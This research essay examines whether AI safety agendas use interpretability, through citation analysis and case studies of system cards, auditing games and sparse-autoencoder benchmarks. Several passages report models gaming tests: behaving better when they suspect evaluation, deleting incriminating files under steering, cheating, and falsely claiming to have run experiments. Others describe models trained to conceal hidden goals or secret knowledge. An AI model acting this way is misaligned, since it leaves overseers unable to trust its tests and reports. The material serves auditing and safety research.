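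For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh had a language model read 3,536 AI safety and AI ethics papers in full and record whether each one refers to the other field. About 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers do. A paper with one reference to the other field counts the same as a paper with thirty, but this is the closest published work in this area to a measure of flow between research communities.

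The model also scored how deeply each paper engages with the other field and how far it integrates the two, both from 1 to 4. These scores would be a poor measure of uptake because they can group papers that borrow a method with papers that ignore the other field. A paper that uses a technique from the other field only as a method scores 2 for integration, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat scores below 3 as low. They would classify the paper as disengaged unless it also discusses the other field's positions.

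### Building the missing table

A study of links between agendas would need to give some papers more than one label. If a model-organism paper also uses probes, it could count as half a paper in each agenda. The analyst should report links from such papers separately, because interpretability researchers may have written the papers, which would make the links weak evidence of uptake by outsiders.

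The labels are harder to obtain than in NLP, where Mosbach and colleagues could rely on conference tracks. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* recommends that major conferences create tracks for different areas of alignment, which would let authors sort their own papers. Until such tracks exist, an analyst has to define each agenda and test the labels against human judgement.

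The study should include preprints and posts, even where citation databases do not. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a review of methods for drawing insights from tables, built a citation graph directly from the papers. It used GROBID, a program that reads reference lists from PDF files, to extract 8,473 references from 180 works, then matched the titles to the works in its collection. The final graph had 999 links, including 40 added after the software missed them. The same method would work for preprints and company reports. Forum posts usually cite with hyperlinks, which a program can collect without reading a reference list.

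A post, a preprint and a conference paper about the same result should count as one work. The analyst could check for gaps like those Conmy found by asking a few researchers in each agenda to list their own output, then seeing how much of it the collection contains.

The result is a table with a row for each citing agenda and a column for each cited one. This example uses invented numbers for 1,000 papers, each of which cites ten others in the set.

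| Citing agenda (invented numbers) | Papers | To interpretability | To evaluations | To scalable oversight | To model organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 400 | 3,400 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Evaluations | 400 | 800 | 2,900 | 200 | 100 |
| Scalable oversight | 150 | 480 | 320 | 650 | 50 |
| Model organisms | 50 | 300 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

By raw counts, evaluations is the heaviest outside user of interpretability, with 800 citations. But it also has eight times as many papers as model organisms. Li and colleagues adjust for size by dividing the actual number of citations by the number expected if authors cited at random:

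Expected citations from agenda i to agenda j = (i's share of papers) × (j's share of papers) × (total citations)

For citations from evaluations to interpretability, this gives 0.4 × 0.4 × 10,000, or 1,600.

| Citing agenda (invented numbers) | Citations to interpretability | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 800 | 1,600 | 0.5 |
| Scalable oversight | 480 | 600 | 0.8 |
| Model organisms | 300 | 200 | 1.5 |

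The adjustment reverses the order by raw count, moving model organisms from last to first. The table also shows that interpretability papers cite model-organism papers 150 times, compared with 200 expected by chance, a ratio of 0.75. In this example, then, model-organism researchers draw on interpretability research more than the reverse.

An agenda can have a ratio below 1 without neglecting interpretability, because researchers mostly cite their own field, which leaves fewer citations for every other field. Among the five AI subfields that Li and colleagues compared, computer vision cited itself at 5.3 times the expected rate and NLP at 4.6 times. The only link between different subfields with a ratio clearly above 1 was from computer vision to machine learning, at 1.1.

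A more informative comparison is between interpretability and the other agendas that the same researchers could have cited. In the invented table, evaluation papers cite interpretability at half the expected rate, but they cite no other outside agenda at a higher one. Model organisms are also cited at half the expected rate, and scalable oversight at a third.

Li and colleagues describe a baseline that holds fixed the number of citations each field makes and receives, but their formula uses only the number of papers. The formula suits a study of uptake better. If every agenda cited interpretability heavily and equally, a baseline that fixed the citations received would already include this popularity, so every ratio would be 1. With either baseline, the analyst should calculate the expected numbers year by year, since an evaluation paper from 2022 could not have cited an interpretability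 paper from 2025.

Two people should then independently read a random sample of 100 of each agenda's citations to interpretability and assign each citation a level of use. A sample of this size would estimate the share at each level to within about ten percentage points. The coders should publish how closely they agreed before they discuss any cases.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's check of their language model shows why the order matters. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa between their own engagement scores and the model's was 0.48. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their scores when the reasons convinced them, which raised kappa to 0.68. The higher figure partly measures how persuasive the model's reasons were, so the lower one better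 indicates how consistently people would apply the scale.

The result can depend on how narrowly analysts define interpretability, whether they count red-teaming as evaluation and which baseline they choose, so they should register these choices before collecting any citations. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) registered a plan for a related study of how alignment papers support their claims. The plan specifies at least 30 papers from four areas, a fixed list of features to look for and two coders.

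So far Navaie has reported a pilot of ten papers with a single coder. None of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim, but the 95% confidence interval for the proportion that do extends to 27.8%. If the full study has 30 papers, each area will have seven or eight on average, which is too few to compare areas reliably. A study of safety agendas would need many more papers from each agenda.

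The registered plan should also state which results would support the critics and which would contradict them. For example, the team could decide that the critics are wrong about an agenda if at least 10% of its sampled citations rely on an interpretability finding, and right if fewer than 2% do.

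## What evaluations, scalable oversight and model-organism research took from interpretability

Until somebody collects those citations, reading individual works gives the best evidence of what safety researchers take from interpretability. A handful of prominent works from 2025 and 2026 can show which levels of use occur, but not how often. For evaluations, Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, are a good choice because they describe internal analyses step by step. For scalable oversight, the natural candidates are papers on debate, on weak models supervising stronger ones and on drawing out what a model knows. For model organisms, they are a well-known 2025 auditing experiment, two follow-ups to the work on emergent misalignment and the 2026 auditing benchmarks.

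The sample probably leans towards works that use interpretability, since people interested in uptake pay the most attention to those. Anthropic also has its own interpretability team, so its system cards don't show what Google DeepMind or OpenAI does before a release.

### Evaluations: subtracting the suspicion of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, describes the test-awareness experiment that Nanda and colleagues later cited. The researchers used 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, the model can delete evidence of its own misconduct while nobody is logging its actions. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the scenarios, but in more than 80 it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

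The team first compared the finished model with an earlier version from the same training run. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and looked for features that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. Several of the features whose activity increased most were related to fake or fictional content.

A feature can become more active without affecting what the model does, so the team then intervened on the model's internal activity. They chose 14 directions in that activity that might represent the idea of being tested. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four were differences in activity between two contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The team steered the model away from one direction at a time. On the 100 scenarios, this made the model mention testing less often for every direction, and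 for some it also made the model misbehave.

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 5% for most directions, 8–9% at most |
| 50 on sabotaging research | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

As a control, the researchers steered with ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The model never misbehaved, so a general disturbance from steering doesn't explain the results for the chosen features. The control is less convincing for steering based on contrasting prompts, because the team did not match its strength to that of the random features. The researchers had adjusted the steering strengths to produce the largest effects that left the output coherent, so the 8–9% is close to a worst case.

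Anthropic raises two other doubts. Steering may have impaired the model's thinking, because in one example the steered model deleted the incriminating files without reasoning about it, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. A direction could also represent both being tested and behaving well, so removing it would remove both. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the features refer to ethics.

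The team also ran a check without steering, sampling ten responses from the earlier version of the model for each of the 100 scenarios. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the test-related features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This suggests that unspoken suspicion of being tested affects the model's unsteered behaviour but explains only a small part of the variation.

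Anthropic concludes that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests. But even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the invented temptations and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. This use of steering counts as reliance on a finding on the four-level scale, because the evaluators' conclusion would be wrong if steering had only damaged the model.

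The card also gives sparse autoencoders a larger role than Nanda did when he credited the success to the contrasting prompts. In longer simulated conversations, at least two directions increased several kinds of misconduct at once, one from the autoencoder feature for fake content and one from a pair of contrasting prompts.

### Whether a release depended on it

The card does not attribute any release decision to these experiments. Anthropic chose the safeguards for Sonnet 4.5 based on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons. The interpretability analysis ends with recommendations for more realistic tests and for making internal audits a standard part of testing before release. Orgad and colleagues list Anthropic's analysis of Claude's internals among their best examples of actionable work. The analysis is concrete and careful, but the card doesn't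 name a decision that it changed, which their definition requires.

A clearer case of a changed decision came two weeks later, and that decision depended on what the model wrote. Anthropic did not publish full results for a set of tests involving blackmail and attempted murder, and it explained why in a passage of the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said it was being tested. Anthropic expected it to have been just as suspicious when it said nothing, because the tests were variants of only three scenarios. The passage doesn't mention the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, though they may have made it easier to take unspoken suspicion seriously.

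Internal analysis has since become a regular part of Anthropic's testing. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoder features, in its alignment assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, the company repeated the steering experiment. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the model's internal activity showed signs of test awareness in about 29% of transcripts. Steering against this awareness made the model more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

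Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a newer tool called a natural language autoencoder, which describes in words the model's internal activity at one point in a text. A second AI system, also based on Claude, used this tool on transcripts to look for places where the internal activity did not match what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

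In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and said it had run tests in which the second version won "decisively", though it had no tool for running code. A careful reader could have caught this false claim from the transcript alone. The descriptions of the model's internal activity included a phrase about "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which is evidence that the model was fabricating and had not just made a mistake. That evidence is only as reliable as the descriptions, which come from a trained model and could themselves be plausible inventions.

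The investigators mostly used this tool on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, which limited what it could have found independently. In those cases, interpretability helped explain suspicious behaviour that another method had found. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns indicated serious misalignment. To check whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities, the company read 800 transcripts without analysing the model's internals.

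Anthropic did raise one risk rating with this model, but for another reason. It moved the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment up from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

Interpretability does contribute to the argument behind such ratings. In one of its risk assessments, Anthropic lists "exploratory" interpretability as support for the claim that the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment. The same list includes model-organism exercises and tests of whether the model can hide messages in its reasoning. With so many kinds of support, a reader can't tell whether the rating would have been different without interpretability. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic also acknowledges the limitation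 that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Measuring test awareness from outside

Anthropic announced its newest models on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Three days later, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticised how the models' system card handles evaluation awareness. The card reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for test awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means a judge, reading descriptions of the model's internal activity, connected its awareness of the test to a specific choice.

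As cheema points out, these scores don't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments gave a rough estimate because the researchers removed the suspected cause and observed the result. The newer score makes it easier to compare models but is weaker evidence about causes, so it is less useful to someone deciding how far to trust a test.

An outsider with no access to the models' internals estimated an effect for the same generation of models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a tempting scenario where the models tend to cheat and added one sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The post describes a few days of tentative work, and these figures come from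 a single scenario.

Adding a sentence takes little effort and gives a figure that the internal score does not. It measures what happens when a model learns that it is being tested, but evaluators also need to know what happens when a model stops suspecting a test. A prompt can assure the model that the situation is real, but the model may not believe it. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, partly addressed this problem in 2025 by editing models' written reasoning, although this method works only on suspicions that a model writes down. They found that awareness of being tested reduced covert misbehaviour.

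Steering is therefore hardest to replace when the model's suspicion is unspoken. Even then, evaluators can instead build tests that look more like real use, which Anthropic also recommends. When the suspicion shows in behaviour, reading transcripts can be enough. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a test of its ability to find obscure information online and decrypted the test's answers.

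All of the experiments on the models' internals come from the company that owns the models. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods require access to a model's weights and internal activity, which developers of proprietary models rarely give to outsiders. Independent evaluators may therefore make little use of interpretability even if they find it valuable. Anthropic's own interpretability researchers did at least some of the work in its system cards, so it is unclear how far this counts as use by researchers outside the field. A citation graph would count Anthropic's evaluations as uptake of interpretability, although the evaluators and interpretability researchers are colleagues working on the same report.

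### Scalable oversight

Prominent work on scalable oversight uses much less interpretability. In debate, one of its main methods, two AI systems argue about a question so that a less capable judge can decide who is right. A known weakness is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that its opponent knows it contains an error but cannot find it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol to prevent this, in which one system divides a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. Their contribution is a mathematical proof about the protocol under certain assumptions, and it uses no findings about the inside of a model.

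Research on weak models that supervise stronger ones is also mostly behavioural. Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li had strong models debate a question and gave the arguments to a weaker model, which then produced better labels for training a strong one. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability widens. They used Elo scores, the chess rating system, to rate models in four games between an overseer and an opponent. With a gap of 400 points, the overseer won about half the time in debate but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games.

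Engels is also an interpretability researcher and worked on the *Pragmatic Vision* paper with Nanda. A graph of shared authors would therefore connect the two agendas through him, even though his oversight study uses no interpretability methods or findings. The results of all three projects would hold without interpretability, so any reference to it could only be a mention.

Drawing out what a model knows is the branch of scalable oversight closest to interpretability. An overseer who could read a model's beliefs directly would have less need to judge its arguments. In early work from 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues searched a model's internal activity for a direction that gave logically consistent answers, so that a statement and its negation would not both come out true. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues pursued a similar aim using the probabilities a model assigns to its answers instead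 of its internal activity. They searched for a set of labels that were consistent with one another and that the model could predict from each other, then trained the model on them. On several standard tasks, this worked as well as training on correct labels.

The resemblance between the two methods illustrates a kind of influence that is hard to classify. If Wen and colleagues took the idea of consistency from the earlier work, they borrowed part of an interpretability method but left out the part that made it interpretability. A coder might label the citation as background after reading it alone, but as borrowing after reading the method. Even then, the coder couldn't tell whether Wen's team would have thought of consistency anyway, since it is a natural thing to look for.

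In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues compared methods that use a model's internals with methods that don't. They trained models to use a piece of secret knowledge while denying that they had it, then gave an AI auditor various tools for discovering the secret. Prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue, were the most effective and need no internal access. Tools that read internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, also beat simple baselines in some settings.

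Interpretability could still become important to debate. A proof that honesty wins assumes that the models try to win, and a model that deliberately argued badly during training would violate that assumption. A probe that detected this behaviour would protect the method, and a paper that depended on such a probe would count as relying on an interpretability finding.

### Model organisms: finding a planted goal

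Model organisms and interpretability have closer ties than either has with scalable oversight. The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a model to try to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this goal. The model learned to exploit errors that these programs supposedly make, even when users would not want the results.

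Four teams who knew nothing about the goal then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the goal, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not discover it.

The design can't separate the effect of internal access from that of access to the training data, because the fourth team lacked both. The result is therefore weaker support for internal access than it appears. Someone who finds documents about reward model errors in the training data may need no further help. Adding one team with only the data and another with only the weights would help show which mattered, though with one team per condition, differences could still reflect the skill of the people involved.

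On the scale of use, the successful teams borrowed a method, because they applied a general tool to a new model and did not depend on an earlier finding about that model. By testing whether auditors can find a hidden goal, the experiment also tested the tools.

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment, an effect of training on narrow misconduct, from behaviour alone, but follow-up studies used interpretability to examine it. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's internal activity before and after such training. They found several features that resemble characters or personas. Strengthening one of these, a "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, while weakening it made the misaligned model behave better. The feature also helped predict which models would become misaligned.

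Also in 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that different misaligned models represent misalignment in similar ways. They extracted a direction from one model and used it to remove much of the misbehaviour in others trained on different data.

In both projects, internal analysis explained the flaw in a way that behavioural tests had not. But the flaw could also be repaired without internal access. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples, which a developer could have tried without knowing about personas. The internal feature would be more useful as an early warning, if it changed before tests revealed the misbehaviour. It would reach the top level of use if a developer stopped or altered a training run because of such a warning.

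### When the tools are on trial

In 2026 several groups turned the auditing game into a standard test and changed its purpose to finding out whether interpretability works. *Would this change your answer? (2026)* describes the method. Researchers plant a behaviour in a model and measure how much a tool helps an AI agent uncover it, compared with an agent that lacks the tool.

*AuditBench (2026)* gave an agent one tool at a time on top of its ordinary abilities. The most successful tools helped the agent question the model better and needed no access to the model's internals. How much the five internal tools helped depended on how the model had acquired its flaw. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the flaw from synthetic documents and were then trained in one particular way not to confess it, but made almost no difference on models that had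 learned it from example conversations. Even in the best case, the internal tools did worse than the best external ones.

A gain of almost seven points could be valuable to an auditor who has both kinds of tools, especially if the tools find different flaws. The comparison didn't test this, because the agent received only one tool at a time. But it shows that an auditor who can choose only one should choose better questioning.

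*Pando* (2026) examines a problem with such comparisons, which it calls the "elicitation confounder". An internal tool may seem to help only because the agent without it asked poor questions. To control for this, the benchmark includes models that explain their behaviour truthfully, models that give no explanation and models that give misleading ones. It compares every internal method with an external method that has the same budget and the same record of the model's answers.

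Questioning the models matched or beat every internal method when they explained themselves truthfully. When explanations were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input affected the output, stood out. Internal access helped only when the tool isolated the features that determined the model's decision. A benchmark full of truthful models will therefore underrate interpretability for developers who worry about models that mislead people about themselves.

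Results were similar on a medical benchmark. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical models. An auditing agent could question each model, or give up two turns of questioning to use an internal tool. On race, all three internal tools improved the agent's chance of finding the bias. On age, steering lowered the agent's score by 0.21. This is a fairer test than one in which tools take up no turns, since real auditors also have limited time.

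The medical study also found that models that talked more about their bias were much easier to catch by questioning (a correlation of 0.79). How much a planted flaw shows in conversation depends partly on how researchers trained the model, so they can make internal tools look better or worse without changing the tools. The main warning in *The Model Organism Lottery (2026)* is that interpretability results on model organisms depend strongly on the training method. *Would this change your answer?* adds that nobody knows whether a tool's success with planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

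This uncertainty affects both agendas. Interpretability researchers who choose tools by their scores on these benchmarks rely on the claim from model-organism research that planted flaws resemble real ones. If that claim is wrong, the ranking of tools could be wrong too.

### How a citation count merges the two directions

A citation count can't distinguish safety research that uses interpretability to study a flawed model from interpretability research that uses a flawed model to test its tools. A benchmark that tests five interpretability tools will normally cite at least one paper for each. If an analyst labels the benchmark as model-organism research, those citations count as at least five outside uses of interpretability, even if the benchmark finds that questioning the model works better than the tools.

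| What the citing paper does | Label on the citing paper | What the count suggests | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a planted flaw with a sparse autoencoder | Model organisms | Safety research used interpretability | The same |
| Tests five internal tools on planted flaws | Model organisms | Safety research used interpretability five times | Researchers put interpretability on trial |
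| Tests five internal tools on planted flaws | Interpretability | Interpretability used model organisms | The same |

The second row can mislead readers about the critics. Suppose interpretability tools keep failing these tests, and researchers respond by publishing more benchmarks. Citations from model-organism papers to interpretability papers would rise with every failure, and so would the ratio of actual to expected citations. An analyst who saw only the numbers might conclude that safety researchers increasingly depend on interpretability.

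Labels for citation intent don't separate papers that test interpretability tools from papers that use them to study something else. "Method" is the correct label both for a paper that tests a sparse autoencoder and for one that uses it to find a hidden goal. To tell them apart, the reader needs to know what the authors wanted to learn. The citation belongs to the testing of interpretability if they already knew the model's flaw and wanted to find out whether a tool could detect it. It belongs to uptake if they wanted to understand the flaw and would have accepted help from any tool.

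A coder should give some papers both labels. In the 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues knew the model's hidden goal but their four teams did not, and the experiment produced evidence about auditing as well as about tools. For such papers, the coder should also note whether an external method had a fair chance to do the same job. There was no fair comparison in the auditing game, because the team without internal access also lacked the data. External methods did have a fair chance in the 2026 benchmarks, where they often outperformed internal ones.

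## When citation counts and usefulness come apart

Sparse autoencoders are a good test case for the gap between citations and usefulness because they have a large literature and several teams have compared them with alternatives that require fewer resources.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers that a model computes at one point in a text, converts it into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original. Training minimises a quantity of this form:

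L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Here x is the model's internal activity, x̂ is its reconstruction, and z is the long list of features. The first term is the reconstruction error, ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should represent, so researchers label them afterwards, usually by having a language model read the texts that activate them. To steer a model, they set one feature to a high value while the model writes.

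Nobody appears to have published a citation analysis of sparse autoencoders, but the volume of follow-up work gives a rough idea of how often they are cited. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey that covers work up to 12 October 2026, includes 138 studies, mostly from 2024 onwards. If each cites a given founding paper, that paper has 138 citations from this group alone. Most of these would come from other interpretability research.

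*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison with other methods, and it used two open models from Google's Gemma family. Each method had to make a model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is 0 if any rating is 0, so an answer that talks about the bridge but ignores the instruction scores 0. A separate test measured how well each method detects a concept in a text.

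| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that edits internal activity | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in average internal activity | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with labelled examples used to choose the feature | 0.157 | 0.917 |
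| Counting words | Not tested | 0.914 |

These results count against sparse autoencoders more than against interpretability, because ReFT-r1 and the difference in averages also use a model's internal activity, and the difference in averages had the best detection score. One of the researchers, Potts, defended interpretability against its sceptics the same year, so the results didn't come from a group hostile to the field.

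Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the result. They took the target concepts from automatic labels for the autoencoders' own features, and such labels often describe single words rather than broader ideas. Using labelled examples to choose the feature instead greatly improved detection, though only to about the level of counting words, and did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better feature labels. They looked for features whose activity predicted the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept at most the 50 best matches from each site. Steering with these features scored about as well on several sites as LoRA did in AxBench, but still below prompting.

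This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA favors feature steering. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that matched a tag best, and they took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of training LoRA on the new topics. Prompting scored higher on the new topics than on the old ones, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

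In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran their own comparison of classifiers that detect harmful intent in users' requests. Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The team expected a classifier that used only a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

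An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar data. A classifier with one autoencoder feature could not fit its own training data, and one with about 20 features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues therefore gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They based the decision partly on other negative results, including AxBench. The method had helped them notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in their data, so they did not call it useless, but they thought they could probably have found these differences without it, given more time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025) reports that simple methods were about as good at spotting such problems,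 and that adding autoencoders to a set of simple probes did not consistently improve results.

The evidence since then is mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire added a note to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* saying that it had deprecated its public demo and API. The note gives no reason, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone found them useful.

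By contrast, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes using autoencoder features to compare large collections of text. The method uncovered bigger differences between datasets than language models did, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behaviour in the company's models. Its researchers start with transcripts in which a model behaved worryingly and identify the important features, which they can then use to monitor other transcripts.

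They also describe the method as unwieldy, because a short transcript can produce millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. A variant that averages activity over a whole conversation turn gave fuller descriptions of what was happening, according to a judge model, but was worse at distinguishing one turn from another.

These results mostly fit Nanda's observation that sparse autoencoders are better for exploring than for finding a known concept. AxBench and the harmful-intent test began with a known concept, while the people doing the dataset comparisons and the transcript analysis didn't know in advance what they were looking for. A count of citations to sparse autoencoders would combine citations for both kinds of task.

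### Use that leaves no citation

A citation graph can also miss uses such as Anthropic's transcript analysis. The company warns that it will probably never write a paper about some of the points in its updates, and a colleague who changes a test because of such an analysis has no reference list in which to cite it.

Ideas can also become so familiar that authors stop crediting them. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the "residual stream" as a widely adopted way of thinking about language models, and cite a 2021 article by Nelson Elhage and colleagues for it. Wu and colleagues also use the term in AxBench, but their reference list doesn't include that article. The list does include a 2022 article by Elhage and colleagues on another subject, so Wu and colleagues probably didn't omit the earlier one because they were unaware of the group's work.

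Citation counts can also miss the use of software. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) cites SAELens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, by linking to its code repository. A database that indexes only papers may have no record to attach that citation to. Jørgensen and Hansen used labels from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing autoencoder features and their labels, as their baseline, but they gave its address in a footnote and left it out of their references.

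Citation analyses can also easily miss posts and web articles. Smith and colleagues thought their negative results were a poor fit for a paper and published them as a post. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported on features from one of Anthropic's Claude models in a web article, which did not appear as a preprint until May 2026. For two years, a database limited to papers could have missed one of the field's best-known results.

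Even a conventional paper can lose citations this way. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, one of the founding papers on sparse autoencoders, appeared as a preprint by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues in 2023 and as a conference paper by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues in 2024. Jørgensen and Hansen cite the preprint, Wu and colleagues cite the conference version, and Barez and colleagues cite the paper under Cunningham's name with the later year. A database that doesn't recognise these as one work will divide the citations among several records.

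### Other distortions

Some distortions would remain even if a database captured every citation.

A citation count taken too early can make useful work look useless. As Barez and colleagues explain, sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of research into sparse coding, including a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field about how simple cells in the visual system might represent natural images. A count made in 2006 could not have shown that paper's value for studying language models. Counts can also overstate a method's usefulness after researchers start to move away from it. Google DeepMind's team lowered its priority for sparse autoencoders in 2025, but projects already under way elsewhere would keep producing papers and citations for some time.

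Field size limits how many citations a paper can get. In the 2026 analysis of three machine learning conferences, an interpretability paper cited by a tenth of its field would get about 66 citations, while a model-organism paper cited by its whole field would get at most five.

Critical citations count the same as approving ones. AxBench cites *Scaling Monosemanticity* among the works that introduced a method it then finds inadequate, and each of those works gains a citation.

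Methods also gain citations by being fashionable. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, sparse autoencoders were the "hot topic" of mechanistic interpretability for a year and a half, yet few studies rigorously compared their usefulness with that of standard methods. A doctoral student can sensibly choose to work on a popular method, and therefore cite it, because it has ready-made software, open problems and reviewers who know the subject, even if it is no better than the alternatives.

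People change their behaviour when a count becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a funder ranked interpretability teams by outside citations, a team could improve its position by releasing a bias dataset instead of finishing a difficult study of a model's internals. Other researchers would cite the dataset whenever they used it, so the team's count would rise without any increase in the use of findings about internals.

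Technical scores for sparse autoencoders have had a similar problem. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team spent much of 2024 measuring progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activity with a given number of features. The scores improved, but the team learned little about whether the method was useful. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that, in many settings, autoencoders fitted to networks with random weights scored about as well on reconstruction and automated interpretability as those fitted to trained networks.

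### Asking what people did differently

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability by its actionability, or how far its findings change decisions outside the field. They grade a work on two scales.

Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" at the low end to exact instructions at the high end. Validation is the evidence that the action achieves something outside interpretability. Geva and colleagues' account of certain layers as a memory scores low on both because it included no specific recommendation, while the editing methods that followed score high on both. A detailed but untested proposal for training models more efficiently would be concrete but not validated.

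Orgad and colleagues also object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with each other. An autoencoder that steers a model better than last year's would pass. They would require it to beat a good prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning, and to leave the model's other abilities intact.

At the 2025 workshop, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer, which suggests that many researchers already find actionability hard to demonstrate. But the reviewers of a flagged paper may have disagreed. If each paper had three reviewers who decided independently, flags in only 8% of reviews would produce about the same figure.

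The founding paper by Huben and colleagues shows how the test and a citation count can give different results. They trained sparse autoencoders on a language model and found features that scored higher on automatic measures of interpretability than those from other methods. They also located, more precisely than earlier methods had, the features the model uses to work out who receives something in a sentence such as "Mary gave a book to John".

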